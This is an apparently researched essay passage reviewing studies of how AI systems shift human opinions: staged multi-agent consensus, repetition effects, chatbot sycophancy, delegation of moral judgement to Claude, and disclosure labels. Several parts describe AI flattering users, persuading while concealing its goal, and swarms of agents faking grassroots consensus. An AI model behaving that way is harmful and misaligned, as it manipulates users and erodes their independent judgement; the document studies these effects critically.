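Some participants became suspicious when all the agents agreed. One wrote that it "looked coordinated or scripted" and asked why nobody was raising a counterpoint. In a companion paper, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) report that people who found the agents repetitive or unresponsive often inferred that the agents were acting together, and held on to their own view more firmly.

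Of the 41 people who faced united opposition, seven grew steadily firmer in their original view of the factual statement, and seven did so on the value statement. These counts don't show how many did so out of suspicion. People who had some support were more likely to grow firmer about values, as 18 of 43 did in each of the other two groups. The supportive agents may have had the same effect on them as a single agreeable chatbot.

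Support could also look staged to participants, some of whom dismissed the agents on their side as "yes-men" and considered the dissenter more independent. Participants trusted the agents more when only one of the three opposed the participant's view than when all three did. They rated the dissenter only slightly lower than the supportive agents, and the difference was not significant, so a liking for agreement may not fully explain the higher trust.

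Some participants may not have noticed the staged opposition. Lee and Lee illustrate the majority condition by quoting a person who wrote that all the AIs had agreed with his or her existing opinion, although the agents had instructions to oppose everyone in that group.

### Advisers that could have disagreed

Agreement is better evidence when the advisers reached their answers separately. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, used such advisers in an experiment with 348 people. Participants predicted, for example, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years or whether someone on a speed date would want to see their date again. They then saw advice from one, three or five AI systems and could revise their answer.

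Each adviser was a decision tree, a model that reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each tree was right in exactly 70% of the test cases, but the trees often disagreed about particular people because the researchers built them from different random samples of the data. GPT-4o only put each tree's reasons into words.

Small panels of AI advisers made people more accurate than a single adviser did, but larger panels did not improve accuracy any more. When the advisers mostly agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, much as one ally did in Asch's experiments. Wide disagreement left people confused. Giving the advisers a more human manner did not increase the pressure to conform on average.

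Some reliance on these panels was sensible. If the trees' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right about 78% of the time. The true figure was probably lower, because all the trees learned from the same 500 cases. In Lee and Lee's chats, the agents' agreement was not evidence that they were right, because the researchers had assigned each agent's side. A user who sees only three matching answers can't tell these situations apart.

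Discussion can also make agents less independent. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues examine how peer agents distort the judgement of the agent making the final decision, partly through conformity. To find out whether several systems really agreed about her quarrel, Anna would do better to ask each one separately than to watch them discuss it.

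### Agents in a group of people

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied people and AI agents in the same group. Groups of 24 played a 40-round game. In each round, two randomly paired players saw the same abstract shape, and each described it in one sentence. The more alike their sentences were, the more they earned. People knew that any partner might be an AI.

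The players settled on descriptions with words such as "rabbit" and "sit" when the group included three agents, and words such as "triangle" and "square" when it had 18 agents and six people. The agents all ran on the same model, so their descriptions were similar from the start, and the agents changed theirs less than people did.

Afterwards, participants reviewed nine of their rounds. For each, they guessed whether their partner had been a person or an AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Believing that the partner was an AI lowered willingness by 0.46 points. Willingness rose by 0.23 points for each standard deviation closer the description was to the group's average.

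In the group with the most agents, people were no longer reluctant to copy an AI, and were more willing to adopt descriptions from partners they thought were AI than from those they thought were human. Yet they agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with the fewest agents did. Chen and colleagues conclude that people can conform to a consensus led by agents without endorsing it.

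This conclusion rests on what six people said they would be willing to do. The participant numbers also imply that each proportion of agents was tested with only one group, so differences between the groups may partly reflect who happened to be in them. In addition, the game paid people to match each other, and no description was more correct than another, so it was reasonable to go along with a phrase they disliked. Willingness to do that is weaker evidence about how people would respond if a group of agents called something morally acceptable.

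### Fabricated majorities online

People on social media may mistake AI accounts for ordinary people. Chen and colleagues connect their results to a 2026 *Science* article by Schroeder and colleagues, which warns that malicious "AI swarms", or coordinated groups of agents, could fake grassroots consensus. Lee and Lee warn of "consensus theater" in politics and commerce. They also describe how one agent could introduce a false source and others could cite it until its claim seemed well supported.

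Lee and Lee mention a persuasion experiment that used undisclosed AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The experiment was withdrawn after a public backlash. It shows that AI accounts can join such a discussion without disclosing what they are, but not that a fabricated majority has changed what any community thinks is right.

The experiments with openly artificial groups show that several agents can make people feel pressure and can sometimes change their opinions within a single session. A majority of agents posing as people might have more influence, because the target would have less reason to suspect that one operator controlled every account. It would also be easier to assemble than Asch's group of people who gave wrong answers on cue, because an operator can add another agent by copying a set of instructions. But Song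 and colleagues' results suggest that adding more agents won't always help if the target starts to feel surrounded.

### From Asch's lines to moral questions

Some of Asch's findings seem to carry over to machines. People can feel left out by agents whose opinion of them has no consequences, and a single dissenter can make a machine consensus easier to resist.

It is less clear whether a machine majority changes moral judgements. When human actors on a video call gave unpopular answers to moral dilemmas, about one participant in seven shifted towards those answers. On Lee and Lee's value statements, 12% of people who faced united opposition switched sides at least once, compared with 9% in each of the other groups. The two studies are only roughly comparable, because the video-call dilemmas were about killing and that study's comparison group answered alone, while everyone in Lee and Lee's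 experiment met some opposition. People might also resist more on a moral question than on tipping, or be more reluctant to be the only one who disagrees.

Uncertainty could increase machines' influence on moral questions. According to research Tsuchiya and Baba review, people conform less to robots and virtual characters than to humans on simple perceptual tasks. On uncertain tasks, such as judging someone's emotions, they become more willing to treat robots' answers as information. Moral questions are often uncertain too, but so were many of the value statements Lee and Lee used.

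Lee and Lee suggest that people treat consensus as a sign of accuracy, which matters less to them when they think they are expressing a preference. If they are right, three agreeing agents could influence Anna on factory farming about as much as they would on koalas if she thinks the question has a right answer, but they should influence her less if she thinks it comes down to personal values.

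## What changes when a few systems answer hundreds of millions of people?

Three agents in a group chat can put pressure on one person. A popular chatbot talks to people one at a time, but it talks to so many that its way of framing a question can reach a user through friends and reading as well as through the user's own chats.

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and over 100 million people pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Around a quarter of adults in the United States and over half in the UK use AI daily, according to surveys cited in *Tailored to you*.

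Chatbots are also taking over some of the work of search engines. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five at Google. OpenAI hasn't said which Google figure it used, and an outside estimate from mid-2025 data was about 12%. These figures don't show how often people ask a chatbot about right and wrong. Some AI text now reaches people without their asking for it, because OpenAI's agents, called dots, watch a user's email and calendar and raise things unprompted.

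### Reaching one person often, or many people a few times

Suppose the main chatbots tend to describe factory farming as a cheap way to feed people, with some drawbacks for animal welfare. Anna could meet that framing when she asks for a recipe, in a search summary about pork prices, and in a supermarket leaflet drafted with a chatbot. The framing would become more familiar to her each time.

In the text-message experiment by Pillai and colleagues, each doubling of the number of times people saw a headline raised its truth rating by about one point out of 100. If that held far beyond the 16 views tested, someone who read a claim 1,024 times would rate it about ten points higher than someone who read it once. Sending the same number of messages to 512 people, two each, would raise 512 ratings by about one point each. A widely used system would therefore change average opinion more by reaching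 many people a few times than by repeating a claim many times to the same person.

People also pass on what they have read. If Anna's online acquaintances often repeat a chatbot's opinion, they are like followers copying an opinion leader, and a thousand of them may provide only a handful of independent opinions. Television news has long given millions of people the same words, but viewers usually know that their neighbours saw the same programme. A colleague who got her opinion from a chatbot may not mention it, and her chatbot will have worded the answer differently from Anna's, so Anna may not realise that the two opinions share a source.

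Human flatterers have to spend time on each target, so they tend to choose people who can do something for them. A chatbot can praise every user, including users with opposite opinions. That could make many people surer of themselves without moving the population towards any one view.

### What researchers have tested on people

No published experiment seems to have had a chatbot repeat a moral claim to people over several days and then measured what they thought of it. Recent work on AI and the illusory truth effect mostly uses language models as subjects. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) ran the same experiment on people and GPT-3 to compare their ratings.

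In the simulation reported in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (September 2026), Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák had four models play social media users. Each model scrolled through five short feeds, with one post appearing in all five, and then rated that post and three new claims. Across 336,000 ratings, one model showed an illusory truth effect, and another gave repeated posts higher ratings on every quality. Repetition had no effect on the third model's truth ratings. The fourth rated repeated posts slightly truer but lower on other qualities. These results help researchers decide which models could stand in for people in a simulation, but they don't directly show how people respond to a chatbot's replies.

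The closest human experiment on repeated claims used AI-written posts. Political campaigns often flood social media with identical copies of one message. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT reword such messages from two American disinformation campaigns, one about a stolen election and one about the pandemic. The paraphrases used a much more varied vocabulary but kept most of the meaning. The researchers then showed 1,200 people the copies, the paraphrases or unrelated control posts.

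Neither kind of repetition reliably made people believe the campaigns' claims. Most participants already found the claims implausible, which left less room for familiarity to increase belief. But participants who read the paraphrases gave higher estimates than the control group of how many people accepted the campaign's broader story. The estimates of those who read identical copies fell in between and did not differ reliably from either group's, so the experiment doesn't establish that rewording works better than copying. It does suggest that repetition can contribute to social proof. Dash and colleagues note that earlier research had found that people overestimate agreement even when a single source repeats itself.

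There is better evidence that people can pick up a consistent leaning over many encounters, though it comes from judgements about faces. In Glickman and Sharot (2024), *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants saw 12 faces for half a second, judged whether they looked more sad or more happy on average, and then saw an AI's answer. The AI's answer was "more sad" about 65% of the time, when the correct figure was 50%.

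Participants chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they used the AI. In the trials with the AI, they gave their own answer for each set of faces before seeing the AI's. These first answers were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no such shift. The AI had learned from people who chose "more sad" only 53% of the time, so it amplified a slight human bias and then passed it on to new people.

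The participants had only half a second, too little time to weigh reasons, and someone who thinks an AI is better at reading faces may be right to learn from it. Anna can think about factory farming for as long as she likes. But the participants also applied the AI's leaning to faces it hadn't yet judged for them. Similarly, a chatbot that was lenient about several quarrels might affect how Anna judged the next one.

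### Opinions that shift without anyone trying

A system can have this kind of influence without being told to persuade. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) asked 1,912 Americans to read short accounts of two events, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests that led to departments of ethnic studies. The accounts came from Wikipedia or GPT-4o, and all were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

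Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), while readers of GPT-4o's default summaries averaged 3.57, a standardised difference of 0.14. The average was 3.67 when the researchers had the model write with a liberal slant and 3.36 when they had it write with a conservative slant. The default summaries therefore had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones.

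The evidence for this finding is limited. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any group, and a further analysis moderately favoured no effect. Every participant read an account before answering the questions, so Wikipedia's framing could explain some of the gap. The study also covered only two events from American history, a narrow basis for a claim about chatbots in general.

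It is also unclear whether this influence was non-rational. A reader who learns more about the strikers' working conditions may have gained a reason to support them, even if the writer left out how the strike hurt everyone else. The selection matters at scale because it went the same way for everybody. GPT-4o tended to frame a wide range of similar events liberally by default. Daniel Karell, the senior researcher, said in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that the effects "are modest but could compound" for frequent users. The experiment couldn't test whether they compound, because each person read the accounts once.

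### Five days of advice

*Tailored to you*, a September 2026 study by researchers at Google DeepMind, had 992 participants talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. One version of the chatbot used information from earlier sessions, another used a survey the participant had filled in, and a third had no information about the participant.

People became more accepting of telling a chatbot intimate things, with the average rating rising by 0.74 points, the largest increase. The rating for seeking advice rose by 0.17. In all three groups, people also found the chatbot more competent and useful, and felt closer to it, as the days went on. Personalisation explained little of these changes. If anything, people with a personalised chatbot ended up slightly less accepting of asking chatbots for advice than those whose chatbot knew nothing about them.

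So repeated use seems to have shifted a norm that nobody had argued for. But every group used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out that answering the same questions twice had some effect. Participants may also have changed their minds because they tried the chatbot and found it helpful, which is a good reason.

People also look to friends, acquaintances and experts for moral views, but participants in two of the three groups became less comfortable asking them for advice. If Anna stopped asking her friends about her quarrels, she would hear fewer people disagree with the chatbot.

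### Moral verdicts in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often people hand moral questions to a chatbot when nobody has asked them to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic.

The researchers looked for conversations with what they call "value judgment distortion potential", in which a user delegates moral judgments to the AI in a way that could replace her own values. A Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest on a four-step scale, and no researcher read them. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

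| Level | What happens in the conversation | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks for value judgements, and the AI becomes the arbiter of right and wrong | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 |

The researchers checked the model's ratings against human ones on a set of test conversations, and over 95% fell within one step of the human rating. That is a lenient standard on a four-step scale. A conversation that a person rated moderate and the model rated severe could still count as a match, so the severe rate is the least certain.

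In the moderate and severe cases, Claude typically judged someone's character, often a partner's, calling them "toxic" or "manipulative". Users nearly always asked for these verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong", and rarely pushed back. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. This fits the experiments in which people preferred a chatbot that took their side.

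Sharma and colleagues apply their rates to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. The same calculation gives roughly half a million conversations a day at the moderate or severe level, about 48,000 of them severe. Other chatbots have different users and behave differently, so their rates could be higher or lower.

These numbers count opportunities for influence. The researchers found no conversation in the main sample where a user's values had visibly been distorted, but they could have detected this only if the user regretted a judgement and said so in the same chat. A user whose view had changed permanently would have had no regret to report. The rates in the table also leave out the gentler influence that Shu and colleagues studied. Someone who reads a slanted summary without asking for a verdict hasn't handed over a moral judgement, although the researchers could have counted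 the summary in a separate category for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs about reality.

### How a small shift can change a majority

Small average effects can matter when a population is evenly divided. As an invented example, suppose a country's attitudes to a ban on sow crates follow a bell curve on a scale from 0 to 100, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. Half the population is above 50 and leans towards the ban. If everyone's attitude then rises by two points, the share above 50 becomes the share that was previously above 48:

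share above 50 = Φ((52 − 50) ÷ 25) = Φ(0.08) ≈ 53%

Here Φ is the proportion of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. In a country with 50 million adults, about 1.6 million would have crossed the middle, though hardly any of them would notice a two-point change in themselves.

The result depends on the starting point and on how many people the chatbot influences. If the mean were 30, the same shift would raise the share above 50 from about 21% to 24%, which would not change the majority. If only a quarter of the population used the chatbot and nobody passed its influence on, the share in the evenly divided country would rise from 50% to just under 51%.

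### Why laboratory shifts may not add up

Effects fade between encounters. Suppose a weekly chat adds two points to Anna's attitude, but half of her total gain wears off before the next one. Her gain after each chat would be 2, then 3, then 3.5, and it would never exceed four points however long she continued. If nothing wore off, she would gain 104 points in a year on a 100-point scale. There must therefore be some fading or resistance, but nobody has measured how much there is for moral views that people repeatedly discuss with a chatbot.

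People also hear opposing arguments, which can undo persuasion. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), GPT-4o talked people into a conspiracy belief, and a corrective conversation then reversed it. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, reports that conversations with the best models moved attitudes on an issue by about 10 points out of 100, while the average persuasive effect of an American political campaign is often zero. Campaigns usually face opponents who are spending money too. If all the main chatbots leaned the same way, people might not hear the other side from any of them.

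Sycophancy complicates the sum further because, unlike shared answers, it pushes people in different directions. In the earlier example of an evenly divided country, suppose the chatbot's default framing moves everyone up by two points, while its tendency to agree moves each person two points further towards the side they already favour. Those above 50 rise by four points, and those below 50 don't move because the two effects cancel. The average attitude rises by two points, as before, but nobody changes sides, so the share in favour is still 50%.

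An ordinary chatbot may not push people apart in this way. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot moved people on both sides towards the middle, which would also leave most of them on the side where they started. A yes-or-no poll could therefore miss a change in a country's moral views that would show up in a survey of how strongly people hold them.

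## Does it help to know that the speaker is an AI or that it wants to persuade?

One way to protect people from influence they might not notice is to show them a notice before a chat, saying that the chatbot is an AI or that someone has instructed it to change their minds. In experiments on political arguments, learning about the instructions made people much harder to persuade, while learning that the speaker was an AI usually made little difference. It is less clear what a notice could do about repetition, apparent consensus or flattery.

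### What people know about persuasion

Most adults know something about how others try to influence them. A shopper who hears that only two sofas are left may suspect that the shop says this every week. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) described how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics, and how they use this knowledge to cope with persuasion attempts. The idea began in marketing research and has since spread to many other fields, according to *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025).

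Recognising an attempt to persuade changes how people process a message. If a woman at a market compliments Anna's coat, the remark seems friendly until Anna notices that the woman sells scarves. Anna then has another explanation for the compliment, so she may give it less weight, look for flaws in whatever the woman says next, or think less of her. She may still decide that she likes one of the scarves, since people who recognise persuasion do not always resist it.

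A disclosure should therefore matter only if it tells people something they didn't already know. For example, few people would react differently to a billboard if it were labeled "advertisement".

### Labels that identify an AI

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, others read that a human policy expert had, and the rest read nothing about the author. On average, the messages shifted support for the policies by 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label made no significant difference compared with no label; the estimated difference was 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points.

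Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it, so most had noticed it. Many also learned something from the AI label, since among people who saw no label, only 31% thought an AI had written the message, while 39% thought a person had. But knowing who wrote a message does not tell readers what the writer wants or change the evidence in the message.

The researchers collected these data in 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since. They had corrected factual errors in the messages. They also called the AI an expert, which may have offset any distrust of machines.

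Knowing that the speaker is an AI could also matter in conversation, because people might think a human more biased than a machine or find it more embarrassing to give way to a human. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against it. Participants believed they were talking either to an AI or to an "expert", which many took to mean a person. Their confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, and the drop did not differ significantly between the AI and "expert" groups.

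In their comments, 21% of participants paired with the "expert" suspected it was an AI, 45% clearly referred to a human, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

The label did matter in a later experiment. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), participants debated a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with a chatbot. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when they knew their partner was an AI, and by almost twice as much when they thought it was a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. Participants also considered the supposed human more neutral.

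Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health questions, and have become warier of it in general. But the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. If suspicious people are also harder to persuade, removing them would make the human label look more effective than it was. The excluded participants started with similar levels of belief, which makes this bias less likely but does not rule it out.

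The broader evidence is closer to Boissin and colleagues' result. A meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 people. AI and human communicators did not differ in how much they changed attitudes or behaviour, though AI changed people's intentions less. Most of these experiments predate today's chatbots. In Cheng and colleagues' study of disputes, believing that an endorsing reply came from a person also made no significant difference to moral ratings.

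Labels seem to matter more when the source is part of the evidence. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), labels on social media posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood because a camera was there, and learning that an AI made the image removes that evidence. The strength of an argument for a flood barrier doesn't depend on its author in the same way.

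If a chatbot tells Anna that factory farming is wrong without giving reasons, she has to rely on its judgement, so knowing that it is an AI could matter. If it describes the sow crate and she can confirm the facts elsewhere, an AI label gives her little reason to discount them. The policy experiments tested messages full of reasons, so they may underestimate how much a label would affect people's responses to verdicts given without reasons.

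### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared an AI label with a disclosure of persuasive intent. They recruited 1,500 adults in the UK in July 2026 and randomly assigned each person one of 60 policy proposals. Participants rated the proposal, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, which was based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, to rely on facts and evidence and not to reveal that its purpose was to persuade.

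One group saw no disclosure. A second group read on a card before the chat that their partner was an AI, and a banner repeated this throughout. The third group's card added that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which their banner also repeated. From the card they also learned which position the chatbot would defend and that it would use facts and expert opinions. The card quoted part of the instructions, including the order to hide the chatbot's goal. The chatbot behaved the same way for everyone and had no information about which card a participant had seen.

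Support for the proposals rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a disclosure and by 13.1 points with the AI label. When the card also revealed the chatbot's intent and instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points.

An experiment can miss a real effect, so a small difference between the first two groups doesn't prove that the label had none. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. They had set that threshold beforehand at 3.7 points in either direction. The data ruled out the label raising or lowering persuasion by that much. After adjusting for participants' starting views, the estimated difference was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08.

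The label probably had so little effect because most participants already knew they were talking to an AI. Even without a label, 98% said afterwards that they had talked to one. If the label had informed the other 2% and halved the chatbot's effect on them, the average shift would have fallen by only about 0.1 points. The experiment shows that labelling an obvious chatbot does little, but it can't show how people would react if they had believed they were talking to a person. Gallegos and colleagues' experiment is more informative about that.

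Disclosing the chatbot's intent increased persuasion knowledge by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale compared with the AI label alone. Participants rated, for example, whether they had been aware during the chat that their partner was trying to persuade them. Those told of the intent also reported arguing back more in their heads and found the chatbot more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. This looks more like closer scrutiny than irritation. However, participants answered these questions after giving their final opinion of the policy, so the answers can't establish that scrutiny caused the smaller shift in opinion.

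Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out other limits. The disclosure combined the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to hide the goal, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Learning about the concealment might explain much of the effect, and a campaign that was open about its aims would have no concealment to disclose. They also tested only one model and one persuasive style, on issues chosen because people's views on them had shifted easily in earlier research. The effect could fade as people get used to such notices.

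Participants also had to complete at least two rounds of chat before continuing the survey. Someone who received the same disclosure from a real campaign might close the window before the chatbot had a chance to persuade her. On the other hand, the researchers' card could have made some participants think they were supposed to resist.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people, such as chatbots, to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI.

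Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's separate rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsors. A chatbot could similarly disclose who is behind it and what they want it to achieve. This would put honest campaigns at a disadvantage to those that lied about their purpose, since participants who saw the intent disclosure considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. Disclosures would therefore need to be compulsory and open to outside checks.

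### Warnings about repeated claims

In all these experiments, the chatbot or written message gave arguments that people could examine. Repetition is harder to resist deliberately, because people may not notice that having encountered a claim before makes it seem more plausible.

Warnings can weaken the effect of repetition if they come early enough. In *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) ran three experiments in which people read trivia claims and later rated the truth of those claims mixed with new ones. In the second experiment, some of the 282 participants learned before reading any claims that half were false. Others learned this only before the final ratings, about twenty minutes later, and a third group received no warning. The table shows how often participants rated claims as more likely true than false.

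| When participants received a warning | New claims rated true | Repeated claims rated true |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 48% | 78% |
| Only before the final ratings | 46% | 80% |
| Before the first reading and again before the final ratings | 53% | 65% |

Repetition added about 31 percentage points without a warning, 34 with a late warning and 12 with an early one. In the first experiment, an early warning still roughly halved the effect when people gave their final ratings three to six days later. Jalbert and colleagues suggest that the late warning failed partly because people had already accepted the claims as true. The late warning may also have added little because the question already asked whether each claim was true.

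The early warnings mostly made people more doubtful of everything they had read before, including the true claims. They did not consistently make people better at telling true claims from false ones.

Ye and colleagues compared results across many studies and found no clear benefit from warnings. The effect of repetition averaged 0.34 standard deviations with an early warning and 0.44 without one, and the difference was not significant after they accounted for other features of the studies. They suggest that many participants were already judging the truth of each claim as they read it, which could make a warning redundant. Studies with and without warnings differ in many other ways, so Jalbert and colleagues' randomised experiments are better evidence that a warning can help. PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* reports a later experiment in which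 early warnings again reduced the effect, whether participants were told that the author had included lies or had ignored the truth.

Telling people about a source's motives may not stop repetition from making its claims seem truer. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, people first read statements labelled either as advertising or as coming from scientific studies. Repetition made statements seem truer with both labels. Since people know that advertisers want to persuade them, this is probably the closest existing test of whether disclosing an intent to persuade would counter the effect of repetition, although a one-word label is much weaker than the card Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used.

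Judging each claim's accuracy on first reading seems to work better, but it may protect people only from false claims they know enough to reject. Jalbert and colleagues infer this limit from Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*. Anna could use what she knows about farms to check a claim about how long sows spend in crates. It is less clear what she could use to check the claim "eating factory-farmed meat is wrong", apart from her own moral judgement and the reasons people give for the claim.

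According to Philosophy Talk's *Say it Enough, They'll Believe It*, people who hear a false claim too often may see the repetition as an attempt to persuade them and believe the claim less. If a chatbot condemned meat in every reply about recipes, Anna would probably notice. But she might not notice the same view repeated across many sources, and a warning at the top of her chats would not cover the others, such as a supermarket leaflet.

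Warnings that a claim may be false also seem poorly suited to countering the moral repetition effect, because someone can be quite sure that a company mistreated animals and still feel less angry on reading about it again. In Effron's experiments, the effect disappeared when people relied on reason rather than emotion, so a useful notice might advise people to think about what happened to the victims and set aside how strongly they feel about it today.

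### Flattery without a plan to persuade

A sycophantic assistant may have no persuasive intent to disclose. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic ChatGPT update that nobody had instructed to win users over to a position. If OpenAI had accurately disclosed the model's instructions, users could have learned only that it was meant to be helpful. Anna might then have become less wary, although the model would still have tended to take her side.

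A better notice would describe the system's behaviour. It could state that the chatbot tends to support whatever users have done, and give its test results on disputes like hers. That would be news to users who consider such a chatbot objective.

Even this might change Anna's opinion of the chatbot more than her opinion of herself, as the title *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* suggests. The shoppers in Chan and Sengupta's study likewise responded to flattery they had recognized as insincere.

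A warning also doesn't provide the information that an agreeable reply left out. If Anna knows that the chatbot favours her, she can treat its approval as weak evidence, but she still hasn't considered that her friend spent the afternoon cooking. She would probably learn more by asking the chatbot to describe the quarrel from her friend's point of view.

### Several voices from one source

When several agents seem to agree, the most useful disclosure may be that they are not independent. If three agents agree that Anna should apologise, she can't learn from an AI label on each that one model wrote all three messages, or that an operator assigned their sides. If she knew that, she could count their agreement as roughly one opinion, or as none if the operator had chosen the verdict.

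An ordinary AI label could be more useful on social media, where Anna would otherwise assume the accounts belong to people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say their results don't apply to AI content in feeds, because users there may not know who or what produced it. But a thousand labelled accounts could still look like a thousand systems that had each reached the same view.

Telling people that several voices share a source may not fully correct their impression of how many people agree, given the research cited by Dash and colleagues on repetition by a single source. But some people already resist AI groups that look coordinated, so confirming that the voices share a source could lead more people to resist. Researchers could test this by showing all participants the same three messages, telling half of them that one model wrote all three, and asking both groups how many people would agree with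 the messages.

### When a warning weakens a good argument

A disclosure that helps people resist persuasion can also make them less likely to accept a correction. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warnings of party bias made a chatbot less effective at correcting mistaken economic beliefs. Among people who had held the mistaken belief strongly, 34.4% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the strongest warning. A milder warning also reduced persuasion, although the chatbot had instructions to stay truthful.

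Labels can have a similar drawback for news. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, according to the title of a 2024 paper, even if the headlines are true or written by people.

People who knew about the chatbot's instructions had good reason for some of this doubt. A chatbot told to defend a policy will select claims that support it, and some of those claims may be wrong. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took their chatbot's instructions from earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. In those experiments, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate under this kind of fact-heavy prompt, compared with 78% under other prompts.

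They had less reason to reject an argument they could check for themselves. If a chatbot working for an animal welfare group tells Anna that a sow can't turn around in her crate, she should wonder what the group has left out, but the group's motives don't affect whether the claim is true. Ideally, a disclosure would make her discount unsupported claims and weak arguments more than good ones. Neither experiment varied the quality of the arguments, so the smaller shifts could reflect better judgement or more resistance to everything the chatbot said.

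## Is a moral change worse for having come by a non-rational route?

Protecting people from an influence makes most sense if something is wrong with it. Suppose factory farming is wrong, and a chatbot gets Anna to believe this by repeating it. Someone could object to how the chatbot treated her or to the quality of her belief, and one objection can be right without the other. For example, a kidnapper who teaches his prisoner algebra has wronged her, but her knowledge of algebra is no worse for it.

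### Influence that bypasses reason

Many philosophers think manipulation wrongs people because it bypasses their capacity to weigh reasons. This idea is hard to turn into a definition of manipulation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if "bypassing" means leaving deliberation no role, the definition covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, but not nagging or guilt trips. If it means any non-rational influence, the definition also covers gruesome warnings on cigarette packets that tell smokers nothing new, and few people would call those manipulative.

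The philosopher Robert Noggle looks instead at the state of mind the influencer is trying to produce. In a 1996 paper, he defined manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. Someone who flattered Anna to make her overrate her own judgement would be manipulating her, as would someone who kept describing the sow in the crate to dull her anger.

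This definition fits tricks better than pressure, because a teenager who nags for a phone isn't deceiving anyone. In 2025, Noggle proposed that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, including acting against one's own better judgement. A parent who buys the phone while still thinking it's a bad idea makes that kind of mistake.

If Anna's new belief is true, it is less obvious what mistake she has made. Massimo Renzo's account fits her case better. He thinks manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, and that they can do this by getting someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason. Renzo writes about actions, but the point seems to carry over to beliefs, since Anna would believe something true only because she has heard it so often.

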